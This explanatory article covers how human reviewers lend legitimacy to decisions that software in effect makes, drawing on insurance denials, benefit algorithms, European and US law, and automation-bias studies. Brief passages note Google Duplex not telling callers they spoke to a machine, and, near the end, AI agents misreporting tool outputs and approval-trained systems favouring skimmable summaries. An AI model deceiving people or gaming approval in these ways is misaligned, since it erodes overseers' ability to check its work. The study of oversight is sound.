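# Human sign-off and human figureheads as cover for machine decisions

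## What a human decision-maker is supposed to add

Governments and companies use software to help decide who receives a benefit, whose insurance claim succeeds and who gets a job interview. In many of these systems a person still approves the result, signs the letter or announces the decision. That person may improve the decision, for instance by catching a mistake, and may also make it easier to accept. A signature can reassure people even when the signer contributed nothing to the outcome.

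In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The US health insurer Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill because the test was not "medically necessary". One of Cigna's medical directors, a doctor employed to review claims, signed the letter. According to ProPublica, a news organisation that investigated the refusal with The Capitol Forum, software had reviewed the claim. An algorithm flagged claims that did not match Cigna's list of accepted tests and procedures for each diagnosis, and doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system existed to speed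 up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them.

The doctor signed the refusal of van Terheyden's claim, and the laws of many US states require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds. Cigna's executives had settled in advance which combinations of test and diagnosis would fail, and the software picked out this claim. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, told ProPublica that it cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, when a full review could cost a few hundred dollars. People had therefore set the rules behind the refusal, but on this account nobody had looked at van Terheyden's claim and concluded that it should fail. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after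 the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. A machine "in effect" decides a case when its output settles the outcome, under rules that people have made.

### Loops and legitimacy

Writers on automation call a person *in the loop* if that person must act, for example by approving, before a machine's output takes effect. A person is *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. If a company's software rejects job applicants and nobody looks at the rejections, humans are *out of the loop*.

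Involving a person doesn't guarantee that the person does any good. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define a human in the loop as anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm. They deliberately include people who cannot achieve what the regulator wanted, because the law often puts such people in that role. By this definition, the Cigna doctors were in the loop 300,000 times. Other writers reserve the term for people with meaningful influence.

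"Legitimacy" has two senses. *Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and should be obeyed. *Normative legitimacy* is actually having that right, whatever people believe. A doctor's signature may strengthen a patient's belief that a refusal is proper without making it proper. Perceived legitimacy still matters. American judges must step aside from a case if they appear partial, even if they are impartial, because courts depend on public faith in them. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) uses this rule to show that the law sometimes protects appearances for their own sake.

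### Nine jobs for the person in the loop

Lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what purpose the human should serve. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible purposes, some of which require the human to have real influence over the outcome, while others require only that a human be present.

The *corrective* role is the most familiar. A person may fix plain errors, adjust a sound general recommendation to an unusual case (such as a treatment plan that assumes blood transfusions when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness), or counteract a bias in the system. These all require the power to change the result. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, charged them and began to garnish their wages without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human reviewer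 had taken part. The comparison is rough, since the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that reviewers helped but still let many false accusations through. The *resilience* role requires a different kind of power. A pilot who is there in case the autopilot fails must be able to shut it off or take over the aircraft.

A person in a *justificatory* role gives reasons for the decision, so that those affected can decide whether to live with it or contest it. The person must understand how the machine reached its result but need not be able to change it. Without that understanding, the explanation is made up afterwards. The *dignitary* role rests on the idea that a person deserves better than to have a machine decide an important matter. In the strong form of this argument, a human presence is itself a mark of respect. In a weaker form, presence is not enough, and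 the human must show respect by doing something, such as hearing the affected person's side.

The *accountability* role splits in a similar way. Someone who has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision can fairly answer for it. Someone who lacks them can still take the blame, and for that purpose, as Crootof and colleagues put it, "mere powerless presence" may suffice. (Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a person whose blame shields the system and its makers.)

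The remaining roles require little judgement from the person. In a *stand-in* role, the human serves as evidence that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, whether or not it works. The three scholars suspect that many humans in the loop are there for this reason, and compare them to "performative royalty". A *"warm body"* is there to preserve a human job. Someone in an *interface* role enters information into the system or passes on its results, and may not be in the loop at all. *Friction* is a partial exception, because the person's involvement slows the process down. Requiring a human to approve each trade would slow high-frequency trading even if the human approved every one. At 1.2 seconds a case, Cigna's doctors hardly slowed the process either.

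Problems arise when a person serves one purpose and the public believes they serve another. For example, professions that want to protect jobs tend to argue that their members catch errors. Sometimes they do, but better software might catch those errors too, and nobody can weigh that option while the aim of protecting jobs stays hidden.

A current Medicare programme shows why the human's intended role matters. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes WISeR, a pilot that began in six US states in January 2026 and requires advance approval for 13 medical services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse. Private companies handle the requests with the help of AI. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal and confirm that the request fails the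 coverage criteria. To correct errors in this role, the clinician needs the power to change the decision. A question-and-answer sheet on the website of Warren County, New Jersey, makes the broader promise that recommendations to refuse will come from a "licensed human clinician, not a machine".

The companies earn a share of the savings from refusals, so they have a reason to want reviewers who agree with the software. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets some incentives against this, since a company loses its payment if the patient wins on appeal and can earn less if its decisions are inaccurate. Critics are unconvinced. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports widespread delays and denials of care, based on about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the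 government. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS itself wrote to four of the six contractors about problems that included backlogs and questionable patterns of denials. These are signs of a badly run programme, but they do not establish that the clinicians approve refusals unread, since a careful but understaffed reviewer also produces a backlog.

### Being in the loop and appearing to be

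Brennan-Marquez and colleagues ask separately whether a human is in the loop and whether one appears to be, two questions that the nine roles do not distinguish. They count a person as in the loop only if that person has some meaningful discretion over particular cases. The possible combinations of answers give four kinds of system.

| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
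| A human appears to be in the loop | Manifest humanity: a judge decides a case in court | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk delivers a refusal that the clerk cannot change |
| No human appears to be in the loop | Faux automation: a remote worker steers a delivery robot that seems to drive itself | Full automation: a lottery draw |

"Skeuomorphic" comes from design, where a skeuomorph is a feature that survives from an older technology as ornament, like the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. The human skeuomorph in the table is a clerk at a US motor vehicle office who turns a driver away because the driver's insurance card is digital rather than on paper. Because the clerk is human, it seems that a good enough argument might work, but the clerk has no authority to make exceptions. The opposite mismatch, in which people do work that appears automated, is also common. Kiwibot,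 a food delivery robot on the Berkeley campus, received directions every five to ten seconds from workers in Colombia. Google's telephone assistant Duplex involved both mismatches. In its first demonstrations it did not tell the people it called that they were talking to a machine, and Google later admitted that a human had started about a quarter of its calls.

Even if the decisions are good, it matters when the apparent decision-maker is not the real one, partly because the people affected can direct their appeals and complaints at the wrong target. Someone who believes that the clerk can help will spend their effort persuading the clerk, but the appeal will have no effect. Under faux automation, people whose posts a human moderator has removed blame an algorithm, when a better algorithm might solve the problem.

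The other reason is that citizens may want to debate whether a machine should make a certain kind of decision at all, and they can hardly do so if they think people are making it. The false human front also hides which remedy is needed. If automation is acceptable, the remedy is to disclose it; otherwise, it is to put a person with real authority back into the process, which costs money and runs against the interests of whoever automated it.

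The three scholars allow that some human fronts may be acceptable. A doctor who breaks the news of a fatal prognosis does something valuable even if software made the prediction, and a familiar human manner may comfort a patient in the care of a robot. But people can weigh such benefits against the harm of deception only if they know about the deception. That condition is hard to meet, because a front may stop providing these benefits once everyone knows about it.

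### Would it have made a difference?

The distinctions in the table depend on whether the person really has influence. A first check, the difference test, is whether the outcome would have changed had the person judged otherwise. The clerk fails it, because the driver would have gone home without a registration even if the clerk had thought the digital card adequate.

Official policy can also leave the human without power, as it did in an Arkansas benefits programme. Bradley Ledgerwood, whose case appears in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), has cerebral palsy and needs help with eating and dressing. The state used to pay for 56 hours of care a week, based on a nurse's assessment. In January 2016 it replaced nurses' discretion with an algorithm. A federal judge later ruled that the state had not given adequate notice of the change,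 which protected more than 7,000 elderly and disabled people, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). When Legal Aid argued that the state could go back to relying on nurses, a federal official refused. The official wrote in an email that the state "may not use nurse discretion" to allocate hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

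The Cigna doctors, by contrast, pass the difference test. A denial needed a doctor's signature, so a doctor who opened van Terheyden's file and found the medical test justified could presumably have stopped the refusal. Yet the machine in effect decided. The difference test detects power over the outcome, which a person can have without using. So it also matters whether the person formed a judgement about the case at all. Agreement with the machine does not settle this, because a conscientious reviewer who reads every file and agrees every time leaves the same record of approvals as one who reads none.

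A decision-maker's power is also a matter of degree. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases, so a doctor might have been free to open one file but unable to open a thousand.

The remedy depends on whether people have power they don't use or have no power at all. People who don't use their power may act differently if they have more time, better records or different incentives, but these changes can be expensive. Muney objected that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. More time would not help the motor vehicle clerk, who needs either the authority to make exceptions or a sign explaining that nobody at the desk has it. Granting authority has drawbacks too. The federal official in the Arkansas dispute rejected professional discretion as "subjective", and the objection has some merit, since an algorithm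 can treat similar cases alike more reliably than a group of nurses.

### Legitimacy cover

A powerless or passive human is harmless in some settings. The more troubling arrangement, *legitimacy cover*, uses visible human involvement to win acceptance for a decision that a machine in effect made. It has three conditions:

1. The machine in effect decides.
2. Someone shows a human as deciding.
3. Acceptance of the decision depends on that showing.

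The motor vehicle clerk probably does not meet the third condition, because most drivers would still go home and look for the paper card if a ticket machine had turned them away. An official who reads out a result and adds that software produced it does not meet the second condition. Unlike skeuomorphic humanity, the conditions also cover people who could have changed the outcome but never tried.

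Cigna's refusals meet the first condition if ProPublica's account is right, and the signed letter meets the second. The third depends on whose acceptance is in question. State regulators expect a doctor to review medical denials, so the signature helped the refusals pass as lawful. It is less clear whether it also persuaded patients. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of them would appeal, but former employees said this was because people would rather pay a few hundred dollars than fight an insurer.

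Humanwashing concerns the language used to describe a system, whereas legitimacy cover concerns how a decision is made and presented. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the term, by analogy with greenwashing, for talk of human oversight that puts a system in the best possible light and omits uncomfortable facts about it. Their main target is the phrase "human in the loop". In early work on remotely operated machines, sensors sent information to a human controller, who sent instructions back to the motors, forming an actual loop. A system that scores benefit claims has no such return path, so using the phrase for it suggests the kind of control people had over those earlier machines. They advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask what effect the human has on decisions and whether there is evidence of it, and say that without such evidence the phrase is likely to be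 humanwashing.

This standard is stricter than the difference test, since a reviewer may change outcomes in ways that nobody has measured. It also applies to different things. A vendor can humanwash a product that has not yet decided any cases, and an insurer can get legitimacy cover from a signature without claiming to have a human in the loop. The promise that WISeR's refusals come from a clinician and "not a machine" might be humanwashing, legitimacy cover, or true, depending on what the clinicians do with the files.

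## How to tell real review from a rubber stamp

In *rubber-stamp review*, a person approves the machine's output without examining it independently. Nobody outside a company can watch its reviewers open each file, but a regulator can look for rubber-stamping by checking whether the reviewers' working conditions make real review possible and testing whether they catch the machine's mistakes.

### Five conditions

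A reviewer needs the authority to change the result, the competence to judge it, enough time, some information that does not come from the machine, and the freedom to disagree without being punished. Removing any one of these conditions while keeping the other four shows that it matters.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft that the department has since revised, gives the example of a property company that uses software to predict which tenants will pay their rent. The software marks one tenant as a bad risk, partly because of past breaches of the lease, and the company decides not to renew it. The software's data don't show that an investigation cleared the tenant of some of those breaches. Suppose an employee now reviews the decision.

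Without *authority*, she cannot change the decision, however well she does everything else. She finds the investigation report, sees the mistake and writes a memo, but the letter to the tenant still goes out because only head office can stop it. The result is *nominal sign-off*, formal human approval that does not affect the decision. The difference test detects this failure. Authority on paper may not be enough either, since senior managers can let a reviewer know which answer they want. The August draft therefore treated freedom from "steering" by upper management as part of a reviewer's authority.

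A reviewer may also lack the authority to question the rule the software applies. In another of the draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a credit card because their credit score is too low. The reviewer confirms only that the software worked and that the score was below the threshold. Under the draft, this counted as meaningful human review, although the reviewer never considered whether the customer would repay. A reviewer with such limited authority can catch a malfunction but can do nothing about a badly chosen threshold.

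*Competence* covers both the subject and the software. Suppose the employee has full authority and the investigation report, but doesn't know that the software counts every recorded breach, proven or not. She assumes the software has already taken the report into account, and approves. Colorado's statute, *Senate Bill 26-189*, addresses this by requiring that reviewers have enough information to understand an output's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind it.

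A reviewer with 400 files to clear in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so she will not reach an investigation report on page 30. The time she needs depends on the kind of error. A mistyped date of birth takes seconds to spot, while a misread medical history could take an hour, so no single minimum would suit every job.

Even with a whole morning, a reviewer who sees only the software's screen, with its score and count of breaches, can't find a mistake that lies in the data behind it. She agrees with the software in good faith, but her agreement adds no evidence that it is right. The Colorado statute requires a reviewer to consider "relevant, available primary evidence", which here would mean the investigation report itself.

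Access to other information may not be enough if the reviewer has learned to see cases as the machine does. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a clinician who supervises a warning system in an intensive care unit. After long use, the system's predictions have reshaped the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger, so the clinician can still override an alert but does so using judgement the system helped form. Baum and Laux's test is whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by independent means, which they accept is a matter of degree.

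The last condition is that disagreement carries no *penalty*. The employee has found the report and understands what it means. Approving the software's output takes one click, but rejecting it requires a written justification to her manager and counts against her monthly target, so she approves it. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that AI systems penalise the person whom European law expects to override them. The August draft in Colorado required companies to protect reviewers from retaliation. Rewarding disagreement would also do damage, since a reviewer with a quota of overrides would soon reverse outputs she thinks are correct.

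Meeting all five conditions makes real review possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a reviewer who has everything she needs may still click "approve" without looking. The Colorado statute therefore also requires that the reviewer not "default to the system output". Someone has to look at the results to find out whether a reviewer defaults in this way.

### What the override rate leaves out

A low override rate (the share of the machine's outputs that reviewers reverse) is as consistent with an accurate machine as with an idle reviewer.

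The override rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer read the files. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 20 wrong, and a reviewer overrides 10 of its decisions. The override rate is 1 per cent whether the reviewer read the files and found 10 real errors or picked 10 cases at random. Each random pick would have a 2 per cent chance of being an error, so the reviewer would catch 0.2 errors on average and have about an 18 per cent chance of catching at least one.

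| What the reviewer does | Override rate | Share of the 20 errors caught | Share of the 980 correct outputs wrongly reversed | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20 |
| Overrides 10 cases at random | 1% | 1% on average | 1% on average | 29.6 on average |
| Overrides 10 real errors | 1% | 50% | 0% | 10 |

The random reviewer is worse than no reviewer, because almost every override replaces a correct decision with a wrong one. This is visible in the two middle columns but not in the override rate. A reviewer who overrides wrong outputs at no higher a rate than correct ones cannot tell the two apart.

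The two shares also show when review is worth having. If the reviewer catches a share *c* of the 20 errors and wrongly reverses a share *f* of the 980 correct outputs, 20(1 − *c*) + 980*f* decisions will be wrong. That is fewer than the original 20 only if *c* is more than 49 times *f*. For example, a reviewer who catches half the errors adds more mistakes than she removes if she reverses more than 10 correct outputs. This standard gets harder to meet as the machine gets more accurate. But this count treats all mistakes as equally bad, and a hospital may accept several needless tests to avoid missing one cancer.

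In ordinary work nobody knows which 20 outputs are wrong, so an auditor has to create cases with known answers. The auditor takes cases that experts have already settled and attaches a wrong machine output to some and the correct output to the rest. The auditor then puts these cases, unmarked, into the reviewer's normal queue. The share of planted errors the reviewer rejects estimates *c*, and the share of known correct outputs she rejects estimates *f*. Airport security agencies use a version of this method when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

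Suppose the auditor plants 50 errors among 500 outputs known to be correct. The reviewer rejects 30 of the errors and 5 of the correct outputs, so *c* is 60 per cent and *f* is 1 per cent. In the pile of 1,000 cases, she would catch 12 of the 20 errors but wrongly reverse about 10 correct outputs, so the number of wrong decisions would fall only from 20 to about 18. Even that gain is uncertain. With 5 reversals in 500, the true value of *f* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.3 per cent, and at the upper end her review would increase the number of wrong decisions. An auditor therefore needs many more correct cases than planted errors.

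Errors planted to test reviewers must resemble the machine's real mistakes, or the test will measure only whether reviewers notice absurdities. An auditor can plant only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of. If planted errors are much more frequent than real ones, reviewers may become more watchful than usual. The auditor also has to withdraw every test case before it affects anyone.

Time records are easier to collect, but they can only rule out real review. At the 1.2 seconds a case that Cigna's doctors averaged, the pile of 1,000 takes 20 minutes. At 20 seconds a case it takes about five and a half hours, and at ten minutes a case it takes more than four working weeks. If nobody could read a typical file in under five minutes, a logged time of 20 seconds proves that the reviewer did not read it. A logged time of ten minutes does not prove that the reviewer read the file, because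 the log only records how long it was open.

### When a decision is "solely" automated

European courts and regulators have had to decide how much a person must contribute before a decision no longer counts as solely automated. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

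Europe's data protection authorities wrote in 2018 guidelines that a company cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", Brennan-Marquez and colleagues report. The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company that adds a person can argue that it no longer applies, and the easiest person to add is one who approves everything. The guidelines reject this argument where, for instance, someone routinely applies the machine's decisions without influencing the result. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Guidelines do not bind courts, but two rulings in 2023 were similarly sceptical of human involvement.

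In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a claim by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber argued that the decisions were not solely automated because its own risk staff had made them. The court rejected this argument because Uber had not shown that the staff's intervention was much more than a symbolic act, or explained what qualifications or knowledge the staff had.

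The Court of Justice of the European Union considered human involvement at a later stage in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, Case C-634/21, which it decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. One lender refused someone a loan after receiving a score. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused consumer loans almost every time an applicant had a poor score.

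The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's decision counted, the agency would have no duties under Article 22, even though it can explain the score and the lender usually cannot. Under the ruling, a refusal signed by a bank employee is not necessarily a human decision, because the score may have settled the outcome before the file reached the bank. It remains open how strongly a lender must draw on the score for the score itself to count as the decision. A lender whose staff investigate every application and usually end up agreeing with the score could argue that they do not draw strongly on it, but would need records of the investigations to be convincing.

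The UK Parliament has since written the idea of meaningful review into statute. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

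The same Act made it easier to automate decisions. Companies may now generally make significant decisions by machine, though tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. People have less protection against automation as a result, but a company that may automate openly also has less reason to have an employee approve decisions without reviewing them.

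### In the loop without overseeing anything

Baum and Laux think the test should be how a person affects the decision process, rather than whether one is present. In place of the loop metaphor, they describe two causal roles. A person in the loop is *constitutive*, meaning that every decision has to pass through them. A person on the loop is *corrective*, meaning that they can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself.

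Baum and Laux see a difference in kind between a computer that carries out its suggestion only if a human approves and one that carries it out unless a human vetoes it within a limited time. If the human falls asleep, the first computer does nothing, while the second carries out all its suggestions. An older scale of automation places the two arrangements next to each other, as if they differed only slightly.

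One definition of a human overseer is someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system consciously and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Signing off on decisions is not enough to meet this definition. A Cigna doctor who signed a batch of denials without reading them was in the loop but did not oversee anything. A supervisor can oversee a system well without approving individual decisions if she watches it attentively and is able to step in.

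An approver who reads every file and refuses the bad outputs does guard against error, but Baum and Laux would describe that approver as holding two roles at once, which they think is risky. Someone who runs a process as part of the daily job may lack the distance needed to judge it, and is exposed to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. They propose having a separate person look at patterns across many decisions, and building in comparisons between the reviewer's judgements and an independent benchmark. Planted errors would provide such a benchmark. An auditor who works from last month's results can improve later decisions, but someone also needs to reopen the cases that went wrong.

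The theory also explains why the record may not show that an overseer is good. If she watches and lets every output through, she has caused none of the outcomes, but she is still useful because she would have stopped a bad one. Outcomes alone cannot show this, but a planted error can, because it creates a situation in which she should act.

Baum and Laux consider Article 14 of the EU's AI Act a better legal model than Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary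 competence, training, authority and support. Baum and Laux conclude that well-run oversight of this kind may protect people better than a human who merely takes part in each decision.

The word "effectively" sets a high standard, but Article 14 of the Act doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, and Baum and Laux acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". Article 14 was originally due to apply from August 2026, but most companies now have until December 2027, according to McClune.

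### Colorado moves the burden of proof

A rejected job applicant cannot know whether a recruiter thought about the application or copied the software's ranking. The employer can find out, and could have kept a record. Colorado based its new rules on that imbalance.

The Colorado statute applies to software that "materially influences" decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. To count, the software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. An employer could claim that the recruiter saw the score but decided independently, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise.

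The state's Attorney General adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that shift the burden of proof to employers. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. If software produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the law presumes that the output materially influenced the decision. An employer who disagrees has to bring evidence. Fisher Phillips, a law firm quoted by Staney, warns that "a human made the final call" is not a rebuttal by itself.

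The evidence that can rebut the presumption is close to what real review requires. The employer can show that the person who decided independently analysed substantial information other than the software's output, and had the reasonably necessary time, authority and expertise to do so. In an example in the rules, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. If the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list, the employer has nothing to rebut it with.

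The presumption determines whether the law covers the software but doesn't settle whether anyone discriminated against the applicant. If the law does cover it, the employer must explain the software's role to a rejected candidate within 30 days. The candidate can also ask for a human review, which the employer must complete within 45 days, and AI "may not assist" in it. The statute grants that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft would have presumed a review reasonable where the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as housing, unless the company could show that a review was impossible or could not change the outcome.

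Like Colorado's, California's rules take effect on 1 January 2027, but they apply only where software makes a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The test does not mention time or penalties. A business that meets it is exempt from the rules, so it has a strong incentive to describe its reviewers as generously as it can.

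In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected to Colorado's presumption on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. Under an October draft, the presumption applied if the reviewer saw the software's output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software would fall under the presumption, and this would happen more often the more accurate the software was. Companies would then have less reason to pay for human review.

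Agreement proves nothing about influence, but that is also a reason to require evidence from the employer, since only the employer can show how its reviewers reached their decisions. Employers can rebut the presumption, and the department had already made a concession to business on how easily they can do so. In August it sought comment on two standards, which differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut. Byte Back (2026), a privacy-law blog, judged Standard No. 2 easier for companies to satisfy, and Crenshaw welcomed it when the department adopted it.

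Crenshaw's worry about incentives applies more strongly to another part of the adopted rules, which also lets an employer cite a decision that went against the software's output as evidence of independence. Under the August draft, a full reversal of the original decision similarly "indicates that human review was meaningful". A reviewer who overrides 10 cases at random could supply such evidence while making the decisions worse, and a company anxious to look independent might encourage this.

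The rules may also change or take effect late. When Staney wrote on 3 December 2026, they had been adopted but were not yet final. A court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI had also suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to fix a violation.

Even with enforcement, the quality of the evidence will depend on what companies record. For reviews that a rejected person requests, the August draft listed the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available and written reasons. These records would show that a doctor spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, but not that a reviewer who spent ten minutes on every case and wrote a plausible paragraph had missed most of the errors.

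## Why reviewers approve what the machine proposes

A reviewer can have authority, enough time and the original evidence, and still approve wrong outputs. In a trial, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues gave reviewers all three and then made the AI fail (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026).

The trial's 48 "physicians" were 30 practising doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI. They could replay a recording as often as they liked and could overrule the AI. The instructions gave its accuracy as 96 per cent, but its real accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to 60, then 50, then zero. Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they answered.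 The other half had to answer first and could revise their answer after seeing it. Requiring an answer first is a technique called *cognitive forcing*, which is meant to make people think about a case before the machine's answer can influence them.

As the AI got worse, the participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first ten recordings to 58 per cent in the last ten. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten, and there were only two possible answers, so the participants accepted 42 per cent of its errors in those ten.

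Judging first did not bring the benefit the researchers expected. In the last ten recordings, the people who had answered first ended up with 52 per cent correct, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm.

The answers people gave before seeing the AI's recommendation stayed about as accurate throughout the trial. Once the AI began to fail, these first answers were better than the final ones, because people were giving up correct answers after seeing the recommendation. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine. Afterwards, only one participant in eight mentioned unprompted that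 the AI had become less reliable, and three in eight did so when asked about changes.

Real systems seldom fall from 90 per cent to zero within 40 cases, and a doctor with a patient in the room would know more than a recording reveals. In the last ten recordings, the researchers also mismatched the sound and its picture, so they cannot tell how much the mismatch contributed to the final result. But the participants had most of what a real review needs, so something other than a lack of time or power must have caused their failure.

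### Automation bias

According to a 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest measurement of automation bias in medicine comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

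Seeing the results of one's decisions may not remove the bias either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with a new drug. An AI had labelled half as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. After each decision, the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered.

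The physicians gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. They later rated its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 70 for the first group and 51 for the second. The right answer for both was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug. Their own choices help explain the error. Because they acted on the label, they left on average only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how many would have recovered anyway. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice that too.

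Information about the machine can reduce automation bias if it concerns the case at hand. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a study of 272 people that compared five ways of presenting an AI's performance. Showing people how the AI had done on similar past cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. Stating its overall accuracy did not. Explanations of the output help less consistently. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis in which explanations helped mainly when checking them took less effort than doing the task unaided, and when people had a reason to check.

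### Workload and long chains of approval

A reviewer who has no time to look at the evidence can miss an error even without being biased. The remedy is more reviewers or fewer cases, but AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and choose their own tools, make both harder to arrange. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that overseeing an agent is a much bigger job than checking a single prediction.

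The user has to follow the agent's plan, its stated reasoning, the tools it picks and their results, which arrive faster than anyone can read. An early error, such as a misreported tool output, can carry through every later step and still leave a final result that looks sound. The agent also keeps asking for permission. If it asks 200 times and one request is harmful, a user who approves everything is right 99.5 per cent of the time, and each harmless request gives the user another reason to stop reading. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue". They cite research in which experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan as a guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

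The paper also describes a loop that could make matters worse. Developers often train and evaluate systems on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these make the next user less careful. The paper presents this as a possibility and reports no new experiment showing that it happens.

Its remedies include limits on what an agent may do without asking, automatic checks for anything that needs no judgement, compulsory breaks, and rotation between tasks. It also recommends presenting related actions together so the reviewer can see how they fit. Grouping makes sense for the steps of one task, but Cigna's doctors also signed their denials in batches, and batching unrelated claims saves time only because nobody reads them.

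### Loss of skill

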